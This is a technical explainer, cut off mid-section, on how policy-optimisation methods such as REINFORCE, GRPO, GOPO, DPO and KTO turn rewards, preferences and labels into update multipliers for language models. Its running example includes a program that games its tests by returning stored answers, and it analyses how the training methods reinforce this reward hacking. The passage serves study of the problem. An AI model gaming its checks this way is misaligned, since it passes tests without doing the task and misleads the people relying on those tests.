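# Advantages, preferences and binary labels as learning signals in policy optimisation

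## One update rule and three kinds of feedback

Policy optimisation is the part of training that uses judgements of a language model's responses to make those responses more or less likely. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy in this sense because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

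A judgement can be a test suite passing or failing a program, a person preferring one answer to another, or a user marking a single answer as good or bad. Researchers have built different algorithms for each kind. REINFORCE, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) work from a scalar advantage, DPO (direct preference optimisation) from pairs of responses, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) from binary labels. All five make the same kind of update, though their loss functions look different. Each takes the direction that makes a response more likely and multiplies it by a number, and they differ mainly in how they compute that number.

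### The score function and REINFORCE

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that response. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the response is a product over tokens and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

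The gradient of this quantity, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the score function. A small step in this direction in parameter space makes $y$ more likely.

Now let $r(x,y)$ be a reward, a number that a verifier, a reward model or a person gives to the response. The goal is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Nobody can evaluate that sum, which runs over every possible response. But the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and substituting this turns the gradient into an average over the model's own responses:

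$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

REINFORCE estimates this average by sampling. It samples some responses, assigns each one a reward, multiplies each response's score function by its reward, and updates the parameters in the direction of the mean. REINFORCE doesn't differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from a unit test or a person's rating.

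The name is an acronym from a 1992 paper by Williams. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it stands for a reward increment equal to a "nonnegative factor" (the learning rate) times an "offset reinforcement" (the reward minus a baseline) times a "characteristic eligibility" (the score function). Replace the middle factor with any number $w$ and the result is the general update:

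$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\; w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The update makes the response more likely if the multiplier $w$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude makes the update stronger. In plain REINFORCE, $w$ is the reward.

### Four responses to one coding prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A verifier runs the program in each response against a set of tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements, also scores each response.

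| Response | What the program does | Reward-model score | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computes the median correctly | 2.0 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers | 3.0 | 1 |
| C | Returns the mean instead | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | Crashes on lists of even length | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose these are the only four responses the model can give, each starts with probability 0.25, and the model has one adjustable number (a logit) per response. The score function for A is then 0.75 for A's logit and −0.25 for each of the others. With a learning rate of 1, a single step changes A's probability from 0.25 to 0.48 if the multiplier is +1, to 0.71 if it is +2, and to 0.11 if it is −1.

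The negative case is less symmetrical than it looks. Apply −1 to the failing response C, and C drops to 0.11 while A, B and D all rise to 0.30. The update removes probability from C without directing it to the honest solution, and the exploit gains exactly as much as A does. (A real network shares its parameters across responses, so pushing on one program also moves others that resemble it. The toy model leaves that out.)

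Response B is a case of reward hacking because it scores well on the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in used in training, without being the working median function the designer wanted. A verifier removes the errors of a learned reward model, and in the table it at least stops B from outscoring A. But the test suite is still a proxy, and B still receives the full reward. *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that verifiable rewards avoid the reward hacking common in training on human feedback.

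None of the algorithms corrects for this by itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that all the methods they compare rely fully on the reward signal when raising or lowering a token's probability. They add that roughly 20% of the annotations are incorrect even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps.

### The gradient-coefficient view

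The same paper is the source of the comparison used here. Shao and colleagues wrote the gradients of several training methods in one form and called the multiplier the gradient coefficient, $GC$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} GC(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

A method is then defined by three choices: the data source $\mathcal D$, the reward function, and the algorithm that converts the reward into a coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen responses, has a coefficient of 1 everywhere. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which imitates only the sampled responses with correct answers, uses a coefficient of 1 for those and 0 for the rest. On the median prompt, it would reinforce A and B equally and learn nothing from C and D.

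In the paper's experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed an online version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on two benchmarks. Both methods sampled from the current model, but GRPO's coefficients vary in size and can be negative. The paper presents the result as evidence that varying the coefficient helps. However, GRPO also used a learned reward model, while the rejection-sampling method used a correctness rule, so the coefficients may not explain the whole difference.

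*DeepSeekMath* does not cover KTO, but KTO also fits the form, as would many other losses. Zhang and colleagues note that the shared structure follows from the chain rule. If a loss depends on the parameters only through the log-probabilities of responses, its gradient must be a weighted sum of score functions. Sharing the form is therefore little evidence that two methods teach a model the same thing. That depends on how the multiplier behaves and which responses it is applied to. In REINFORCE, the reward alone determines the multiplier. In DPO and KTO, it also depends on the model's current probabilities, so the same feedback on the same response gets a different multiplier later in training.

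Later work has mostly split the formula into more parts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), separates the choice of prompts from the choice of responses, and splits the coefficient into an advantage, a correction for stale samples, normalisation and regularisation. In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) start from $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ instead of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and get four parts: a mask that switches off unstable updates, a probability in the denominator, an advantage estimate and the likelihood gradient. (They call the denominator the "reference policy", which is unrelated to the frozen reference model described below.) *LaViDa-R1* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps, and combines GRPO,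 supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N self-distillation and an online form of DPO in one weighted policy gradient.

### Where advantages, pairs and labels come from

To compute advantages, the algorithm samples responses from the model, gets a score for each from a verifier, a reward model or a person, and subtracts a baseline such as the average score. A judge creates a preference pair by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. A desirability label is a judgement of one response on its own, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down.

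One form of feedback can be converted into another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, made most of their labels by splitting preference pairs and assuming that each winner was desirable and each loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive, since the loser of a pair may still be a good answer. They suggest using a threshold to convert numerical ratings into labels. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) groups the methods differently, putting PPO and GRPO together because they estimate advantages, and DPO and KTO together because they learn to separate good from bad behaviour in a fixed dataset.

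A verifier's 1 and a "desirable" label are easy to confuse because each is a single bit about a single response. The verifier's 1 is a reward, which the algorithm converts into an advantage before using it as a multiplier in the update. If all the responses in a GRPO group pass, every advantage is zero and none of the responses is reinforced, a degenerate case that Wang and colleagues describe. A desirability label goes directly into the loss, where it selects either the formula for good responses or the one for bad responses, and this fixes the sign of the multiplier. The size of the multiplier depends on how far the model has already moved, and no other response's label enters the calculation.

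So the difference lies in the algorithm, and the same bit of feedback can be used either way. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed this by running a variant of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. This variant performed as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama, although it was sensitive to its hyperparameters.

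### The reference model and the KL penalty

Maximising a proxy reward with no restraint tends to carry a model a long way from sensible text. The usual restraint is a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift between the two as the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the trained model's responses, and the objective subtracts it with a weight $\beta$:

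$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

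The penalty changes only the multiplier. Differentiating the objective produces the REINFORCE term with $r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ in place of $r$, plus a leftover term proportional to $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$. The leftover term vanishes: it equals $\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$, the gradient of a sum that is always 1. What remains is

$$w=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

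Suppose training has made each token in a 200-token response 5% more probable. The log-ratio is then about 9.8, and with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty subtracts almost 1.0 from the multiplier, which would cancel nearly all of a verifier reward of 1.

How much protection does this give against response B? The objective has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

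where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the reward-model scores from the table, equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.65 and A only 0.24. The verifier's rewards give A and B 0.37 each. If the reference model already treats the exploit as rare, the penalty helps more. Say B starts out 100 times less likely than A. Under the reward-model scores and $\beta=1$, it ends up 37 times less likely, but at $\beta=0.1$ it ends up about 220 times *more* likely. The penalty buys protection in proportion to how unlikely the hack was to begin with, and a small enough $\beta$ spends all of it.

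The penalty has become optional in practice. Lambert reports that many projects training reasoning models on verifiable rewards omit it, and Wang and colleagues list the recent model families OLMo 3 and Magistral among those trained without it.

The reference model has a further use. Taking logarithms of the optimum and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

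We can therefore recover the reward a model is optimal for, up to a constant for each prompt, by comparing its response probabilities with the reference model's. The log-ratio for the model in training, written $h_\theta(x,y)$ and equal to $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ minus $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, is the implicit reward. (DPO's version is $\beta h_\theta$, while KTO's leaves out the $\beta$ and applies it later.) The constant is hard to compute because it depends on $Z(x)$, which sums over all possible responses. Zhang and colleagues remove it by choosing multipliers that sum to zero across the responses to a prompt, so any term shared by all the responses cancels. Preference pairs also remove it, through the preference model that most of this work uses.

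### The Bradley-Terry model of preferences

The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden reward and that the difference between two rewards sets how often a judge prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers usually fit reward models by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Under this formula, the scores in the table imply that a judge picks B over A 73% of the time and A over C 82% of the time.

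The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change its predictions. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response, so it cancels when the implicit reward is substituted for $r$. This leaves $\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(x,y_1)-\beta h_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$, which depends only on the probabilities of the two responses under the two models. DPO trains on this expression directly, without a separate reward model.

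The cancellation also discards information. C and D have equal scores, so a judge comparing them picks each one half the time. The dataset still records a winner and a loser, and the pair doesn't show that both programs fail.

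## Scalar advantages: how baselines and normalisation set the multiplier

Plain REINFORCE uses the reward itself as the multiplier, which works badly when most rewards are positive. On the median prompt, response C wrongly returns the mean and gets a score of 0.5 from the reward model, well below average. If the model samples only C, the multiplier is still +0.5, and in the four-response toy model one step raises C's probability from 0.25 to 0.35. Over enough samples the error averages out, because sampling A or B produces larger updates that lower C's probability. But a training batch may hold only a few responses to each prompt, so much of any one update is noise.

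An advantage reduces that noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on this prompt, from the reward. If the baseline is the average of the four scores, 1.5, C's multiplier becomes −1, and the same step lowers C's probability to 0.11.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

Let the baseline $b(x)$ depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response. Then

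$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta J-b(x)\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the sum is zero and the baseline drops out. The same identity removed the leftover term from the KL penalty.

The proof holds for any value of $b$, so even a baseline of −40 gives the right gradient on average, but the choice of $b$ affects the variance. In the toy model, the variance of a one-sample update, summed over the four logits, is 2.25 without a baseline and 0.56 with a baseline of 1.5, so plain REINFORCE would need four times as many samples to estimate the gradient equally well.

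The baseline $b$ must be independent of the sampled response. If $b$ were the response's own reward, every multiplier would be zero and the model would learn nothing. But $b$ may depend on other responses to the same prompt, because the model samples them independently.

### Learned and sampled baselines

PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward that will follow from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the network predicted. PPO computes it for each token using generalised advantage estimation, which can also replace part of the observed reward with the network's later predictions. Errors in those later predictions can bias the gradient, but an error in the baseline itself only adds noise. If the network predicts 2.5 for the median prompt instead of 1.5, the correct solution A gets a multiplier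 of −0.5 and loses probability whenever the model samples it. The average gradient is still correct because C and D get the lower multiplier of −2, but the variance rises from 0.56 to 1.31.

Shao and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding this network. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. The reward model also usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token.

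The alternative is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, samples $N$ responses and uses the mean reward of the other $N-1$ as the baseline for each. For response B, the mean reward of the others is 1.0, so its advantage is 2.0. The baseline doesn't depend on B, so the proof applies and the estimate is unbiased.

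GRPO subtracts the mean $\bar r$ of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Including the response's own reward breaks the independence condition, but the damage is trivial:

$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{N-1}{N}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)$$

Subtracting the mean reward of the whole group, including the sample being scored, gives RLOO's advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. The expected gradient is therefore 3/4 of RLOO's for a group of four and 63/64 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference. Dr. GRPO, a later variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so its advantages are RLOO's times this constant.

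Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change because the standard deviation varies between prompts. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that the division makes GRPO a biased estimator of the gradient of expected reward.

On the running example, the multipliers are:

| Method | Reward-model scores: A, B, C, D | Verifier rewards: A, B, C, D |
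|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| RLOO | 0.67, 2.00, −1.33, −1.33 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.50, 1.50, −1.00, −1.00 | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| GRPO | 0.47, 1.41, −0.94, −0.94 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

If a batch contains each response once, a GRPO step on the reward-model scores raises the probability of B from 0.25 to 0.34 and of A to 0.27, while C and D each drop to 0.19. With verifier rewards, A and B both rise to 0.31.

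RLOO, Dr. GRPO and GRPO all give B three times A's multiplier when they use the reward-model scores, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the relative weights of responses to the same prompt. It does make the update independent of the reward's scale (doubling every score doubles RLOO's advantages but leaves GRPO's unchanged), and it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

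Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 144,000 mathematics questions. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The gains show that a group mean can serve as the baseline without a value network, but they don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

(PPO and GRPO also multiply each term by a clipped importance ratio, a correction for responses sampled from a slightly older model. With one update per batch of fresh responses, as in the *DeepSeekMath* run, the ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing.)

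### What each multiplier maximises when rewards are 0 or 1

If GRPO's gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, is it the gradient of something else? Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, answer this for 0/1 rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled response is correct, and suppose an algorithm uses the multiplier $w_+$ for correct responses and $w_-$ for incorrect ones. The expected update is

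$$w_+\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+w_-\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=(w_+-w_-)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

because the first sum is $\nabla_\theta p$ and the second is $-\nabla_\theta p$. So for any one prompt, all such algorithms move in the same expected direction, and only the gap between the two multipliers matters. A function $h(p)$ has the gradient $h'(p)\nabla_\theta p$. An algorithm with gap $g(p)$ is therefore doing gradient ascent on whichever function has $g(p)$ as its derivative.

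For REINFORCE, the gap between the two multipliers is $1-0=1$, and the function it maximises is $p$ itself. A baseline subtracts the same amount from both multipliers and leaves the gap at 1, so RLOO also maximises $p$. Dr. GRPO does too, up to its constant factor.

Rejection sampling keeps only the correct responses and averages their score functions. In a large group of $N$ responses, about $pN$ are correct. Dividing by $pN$ instead of $N$ is equivalent to using a multiplier of $1/p$ for each correct response and 0 for the others. The gap between these multipliers is $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$. An algorithm that gives correct responses a multiplier of 1 and divides by $N$ is REINFORCE.

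GRPO subtracts $p$ and divides by the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap is

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}-\frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p$$

Thrampoulidis and colleagues arrive at the same function in a different way. They note that statisticians call it a variance-stabilising transformation, because applying it to an observed success rate makes the sampling noise about the same size whatever the true rate.

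The gap is the weight a prompt receives:

| Method | Function maximised | Weight at p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO, Dr. GRPO | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | nearly $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | nearly $\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

The word "nearly" is needed because real groups are finite. In a group of $N$, the multipliers depend on how many of the other responses are correct, so Davis and Recht average the gap over that count. For rejection sampling, the average is $\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)/p$. With eight responses and $p=0.1$, that is 5.7 instead of the infinite-group value of 10, because 43% of groups contain no correct response and give no update. GRPO's weights at $N=8$ flatten to about 2.3, 1.9 and 2.3. An algorithm can maximise $\log p$ exactly by sampling until it has a set number of correct responses, but this takes many samples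 on hard prompts.

The table's weights multiply $\nabla_\theta p$, which is itself small when $p$ is near 0 or 1 because it equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average score functions of correct and incorrect responses. As multipliers of that difference, the weights at the three success rates are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 for REINFORCE, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for GRPO, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for rejection sampling. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to prompts of middling difficulty, even though its weight in the table is smallest there. REINFORCE favours them more sharply, while rejection sampling favours the hardest prompts.

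Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of rescaling matters much. With a single prompt, every increasing function of $p$ has the same optimum. With many prompts, the functions still share an optimum if the model is expressive enough to put all its probability on correct responses to every prompt. They see no reason to prefer any rescaling to plain $p$, and they compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the one over log loss and hinge loss in classification, where the better choice varies by task. They allow that the rescaling can affect how optimisation proceeds. This could matter in most practical cases, since a training run has a limited number of steps and an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Their argument is mathematical and they report no training runs, so they can't say how large the effect is.

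The derivation also works backwards, so one can choose a function and differentiate it to get the multipliers. Thrampoulidis and colleagues do this for Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. Since Pass@K equals $1-(1-p)^K$, its weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. For $K=4$, the weights at the three success rates are 2.9, 0.5 and 0.004, so a prompt the model usually solves has almost no effect on the update. They also analyse multiplying GRPO's advantages by one minus the observed success rate to favour hard prompts. The weights become 3, 1 and 0.33, and the function is $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The second term is largest at $p=0.5$, and they interpret it as a regulariser that keeps the model exploring by leaving some probability on wrong responses.

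### Groups with equal rewards

A group with equal rewards, whether all passes or all failures, gives no update because each reward minus the mean is zero, and rescaling leaves it at zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations of GRPO add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

This happens often when prompts are very hard or very easy. With eight responses and $p=0.1$, all eight fail 43% of the time, and at $p=0.01$ they all fail 92% of the time. At $p=0.9$, all eight pass 43% of the time. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer to a hard prompt, no version of the policy gradient can make progress.

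When all eight responses in a group pass, a multiplier of zero is better than plain REINFORCE's multiplier of 1, which would reinforce whatever the model happened to sample. But the model also gets no update when passing responses differ in ways the verifier can't detect. From a group of four As and four Bs, it doesn't learn which program is honest.

Exact ties are less common with a reward model's scores. But nearly equal scores have a tiny standard deviation, and dividing by it can turn a meaningless difference into an advantage as large as a meaningful difference would produce.

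### Many policies reach the maximum

More than one policy reaches the optimum that Davis and Recht describe. On the median prompt, $p=1$ for a model that always answers A, one that always answers B, and any mixture of the two. All earn the maximum reward, and any increasing function of $p$ has the same value for each of them.

The policy that gradient ascent reaches depends on where it starts. In the toy model, the derivative of $p$ with respect to a correct response's logit is that response's probability times $1-p$. If A starts at probability 0.4 and B at 0.1, the first step raises A's logit four times as much as B's, and the gap widens with each later step. REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO all follow $\nabla_\theta p$ in expectation, so all three favour whichever correct response is already more common.

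*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) identifies which always-correct policy a KL penalty selects as its weight $\beta$ shrinks to zero. With 0/1 rewards, the optimal policy under the penalty is the reference model with the probability of every correct response multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, then renormalised. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of incorrect responses goes to zero, while the correct ones keep their original proportions. The limit is the filtered model, meaning the reference model conditioned on being correct, and it is the closest always-correct policy to the reference model in KL divergence.

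This changes the outlook for a rare exploit, which the reward-model scores could turn into the likeliest answer at a small $\beta$. With verifier rewards, if B starts out 100 times less likely than A, it stays 100 times less likely at every $\beta$, because the verifier gives both responses the same reward. (The verifier still never pushes B *below* its original share of the correct answers.)

The same formula shows why $\beta$ is hard to interpret. For the optimal policy to be correct 90% of the time, $\beta$ has to be 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate and calculating $\beta$ from it.

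The result makes two mild assumptions: the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, and the verifier accepts at least two responses and rejects at least one. It also makes a much stronger one, that the optimiser can reach any distribution, and Dymetman argues that real networks violate it. A network can learn to produce one correct answer every time by memorising a single sequence of tokens. To match the filtered model, it has to adjust its probabilities at every token so that the correct sequences come out in exactly the right proportions, and for some verifiers no standard language model can do this. Between two policies that the network can represent, the penalised objective differs by the difference in their success rates minus $\beta$ times the difference in their KL divergences. When $\beta$ is small, a slight advantage in success rate outweighs a large loss of diversity.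 Reducing $\beta$ can therefore drive the network towards repeating a few safe answers, although the ideal optimum would keep every correct one.

Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough to compute exactly. It generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which makes 27 possible sequences, and the verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of third token depends only on the second, so it can't represent the filtered model. The trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token at $\beta=0.2$, and 97% on just one sequence at $\beta=0.1$. At small $\beta$, its total variation distance from the filtered model (on a scale from 0 to 1) settles near 0.67, while the closest policy of the same restricted form is about 0.37 away.

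Even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed when Dymetman trained it at a small $\beta$ from the start. Training it first at a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem, so some of the collapse comes from the path the optimiser takes. Dymetman predicts the link between small $\beta$ and collapse qualitatively but does not prove it, and the experiment has only 27 sequences, which makes it much simpler than training a language model.

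Results from larger models are at least consistent with it. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on verifiable rewards raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, sometimes below the base model's. Shao and colleagues found a milder effect in *DeepSeekMath*, where reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but not Pass@K. This suggests that the model became more reliable at giving answers it could already find, but found few new ones.

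### Ranks instead of scores

The rescalings of 0/1 rewards leave the proportions within a group alone. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, change them. Their method, group ordinal policy optimisation, discards the sizes of the rewards and keeps only their order. The best of $N$ responses gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced:

$$A_i=2-\frac{4\,(\mathrm{rank}_i-1)}{N-1}$$

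Choi and colleagues reason that reward models learn from pairwise choices, so they identify the better response more reliably than they estimate how much better it is.

Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores B at 30 instead of 3. The group mean rises to 8.25 and GRPO's advantage for A falls from 0.47 to −0.50, so one bad score makes the algorithm penalise the correct program. Under GOPO, B gets 2 and A gets 0.67 whether B scores 3 or 30. Ranking limits the damage from an exaggerated score, but it can't correct a wrong order, so B still gets the largest advantage.

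One drawback of ranking is that it discards the size of reward differences, which is meaningful in the Bradley-Terry model. There, a one-point gap predicts a clear preference and a gap of 0.01 predicts nearly even odds, but GOPO treats both gaps the same. The formula also gives every response its own rank, so one of C and D gets −0.67 and the other −2, even though their scores are identical. With 0/1 rewards nearly every response is tied, and Choi and colleagues intend the method for tasks without a verifier.

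The experiments compared GOPO with GRPO on summarisation, chat and instruction following, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and eight responses per prompt. For summarisation and chat, GPT-5 judged the two methods' outputs at matched points in training. GOPO's win rate ranged from 0.46 to 0.62. It was most consistent in summarisation with the largest model, where it never fell below 0.52. In chat, it was below 0.5 at several checkpoints. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps GRPO took.

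GOPO's speed-up may come from larger multipliers rather than from the ranking. GRPO's normalisation gives its advantages a mean square of 1, while GOPO's have a mean square of $\frac{4(N+1)}{3(N-1)}$, or 1.71 for eight responses. GOPO's multipliers are therefore about 31% larger on average. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio and link it to faster learning and a steeper rise in KL divergence from the reference model, so GOPO may be ahead at a given step count only because its model has moved further. Scaling GOPO's advantages down to GRPO's size, or comparing the two at equal KL divergence, would show how much the ranking contributes.

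### Gating the advantage by surprise

In all the methods so far, the advantage ignores how likely the response was. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, makes it matter. The method computes an action's surprisal, $-\log\pi_\theta$, which is large for unlikely actions. It multiplies the surprisal by the advantage to get a quantity Osband calls delight, and passes that through a sigmoid to get a gate between 0 and 1. The new multiplier is the gate times the advantage:

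$$w=\sigma\big(-A\log\pi_\theta\big)\,A$$

For an advantage of +1, the gate simplifies to $1/(1+\pi_\theta)$, and for −1 it is $\pi_\theta/(1+\pi_\theta)$. On the median prompt, where each response has probability 0.25 and the verifier gives advantages of ±1, the multipliers are +0.8 for A and B and −0.2 for C and D. An action with a probability of 0.01 gets +0.99 if it succeeds and only −0.01 if it fails. Osband reasons that the model already avoids a rare failure, so making it even less likely gains little, whereas a rare success is a discovery worth keeping. The gate does not distinguish between kinds of discovery, so a newly found exploit that passes the tests gets the same boost.

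Osband proves two results for simplified bandit problems, in which the learner makes a single choice and sees its reward. In the first, one action is correct and all the incorrect ones are equally likely. Gating then leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and reduces the noise. With 100 actions and a 50% chance of choosing correctly, gating cuts the average misalignment between the update and the true gradient to about 4% of its ungated value.

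Osband's second result is a proof that, with two problems, gating always moves the expected update closer to the gradient of $\log p$. Osband treats this gradient as the ideal, and supervised learning follows it when it has the correct labels. The ordinary policy gradient weights each problem by its current success probability, since $\nabla_\theta p=p\,\nabla_\theta\log p$, so a problem at $p=0.9$ counts nine times as much as one at $p=0.1$. Gating reduces that ratio to about five. It changes the average update as well as the noise around it, so more samples can't produce the same effect.

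Osband's complaint that easy problems dominate training needs qualifying, because the weights multiply $\nabla_\theta\log p$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. In the toy model, REINFORCE pushes a problem at $p=0.99$ much less than one at $p=0.5$. But its push is the same at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, so it doesn't favour hard problems over equally lopsided easy ones. Osband's argument still concerns the course of training, where Davis and Recht concede that the choice of function could matter.

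The experiments are small but varied. Osband turned MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into a reinforcement-learning problem by telling the network only whether its guess was right. The gated method closed about half the gap between the ordinary policy gradient and supervised learning, and it still did better than the policy gradient with 100 guesses per image, when sampling noise is low. In a second test, small transformers learned to output a sequence of tokens in reverse. The gated method made fewer errors than REINFORCE, PPO and a third baseline, and the difference grew with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. It also matched or beat the best baseline on most of 28 simulated control tasks.

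Osband leaves open whether these results carry over to large-scale transformer training or learning from human feedback. One practical question is whether to treat the whole response or each token as an action. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a surprisal of about 45. If the gate applied to the whole response, it would remove failures almost completely and pass successes at full strength, much as rejection sampling does. If it applies to each token, as in the reversal task, it hardly distinguishes success from failure where the model is nearly certain of the next token. It distinguishes them mainly at the few points where the model could have chosen a different token.

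## Preference pairs: a multiplier that depends on the other response

An advantage is computed from a score for each response, but a preference pair records only which of two responses a judge picked. DPO therefore uses the model's own probabilities to set the size of its multiplier. The update is large when those probabilities favour the rejected response and small when they already favour the chosen one.

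### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the expected reward minus a KL penalty. For one prompt, both terms are averages over the model's responses, so they combine:

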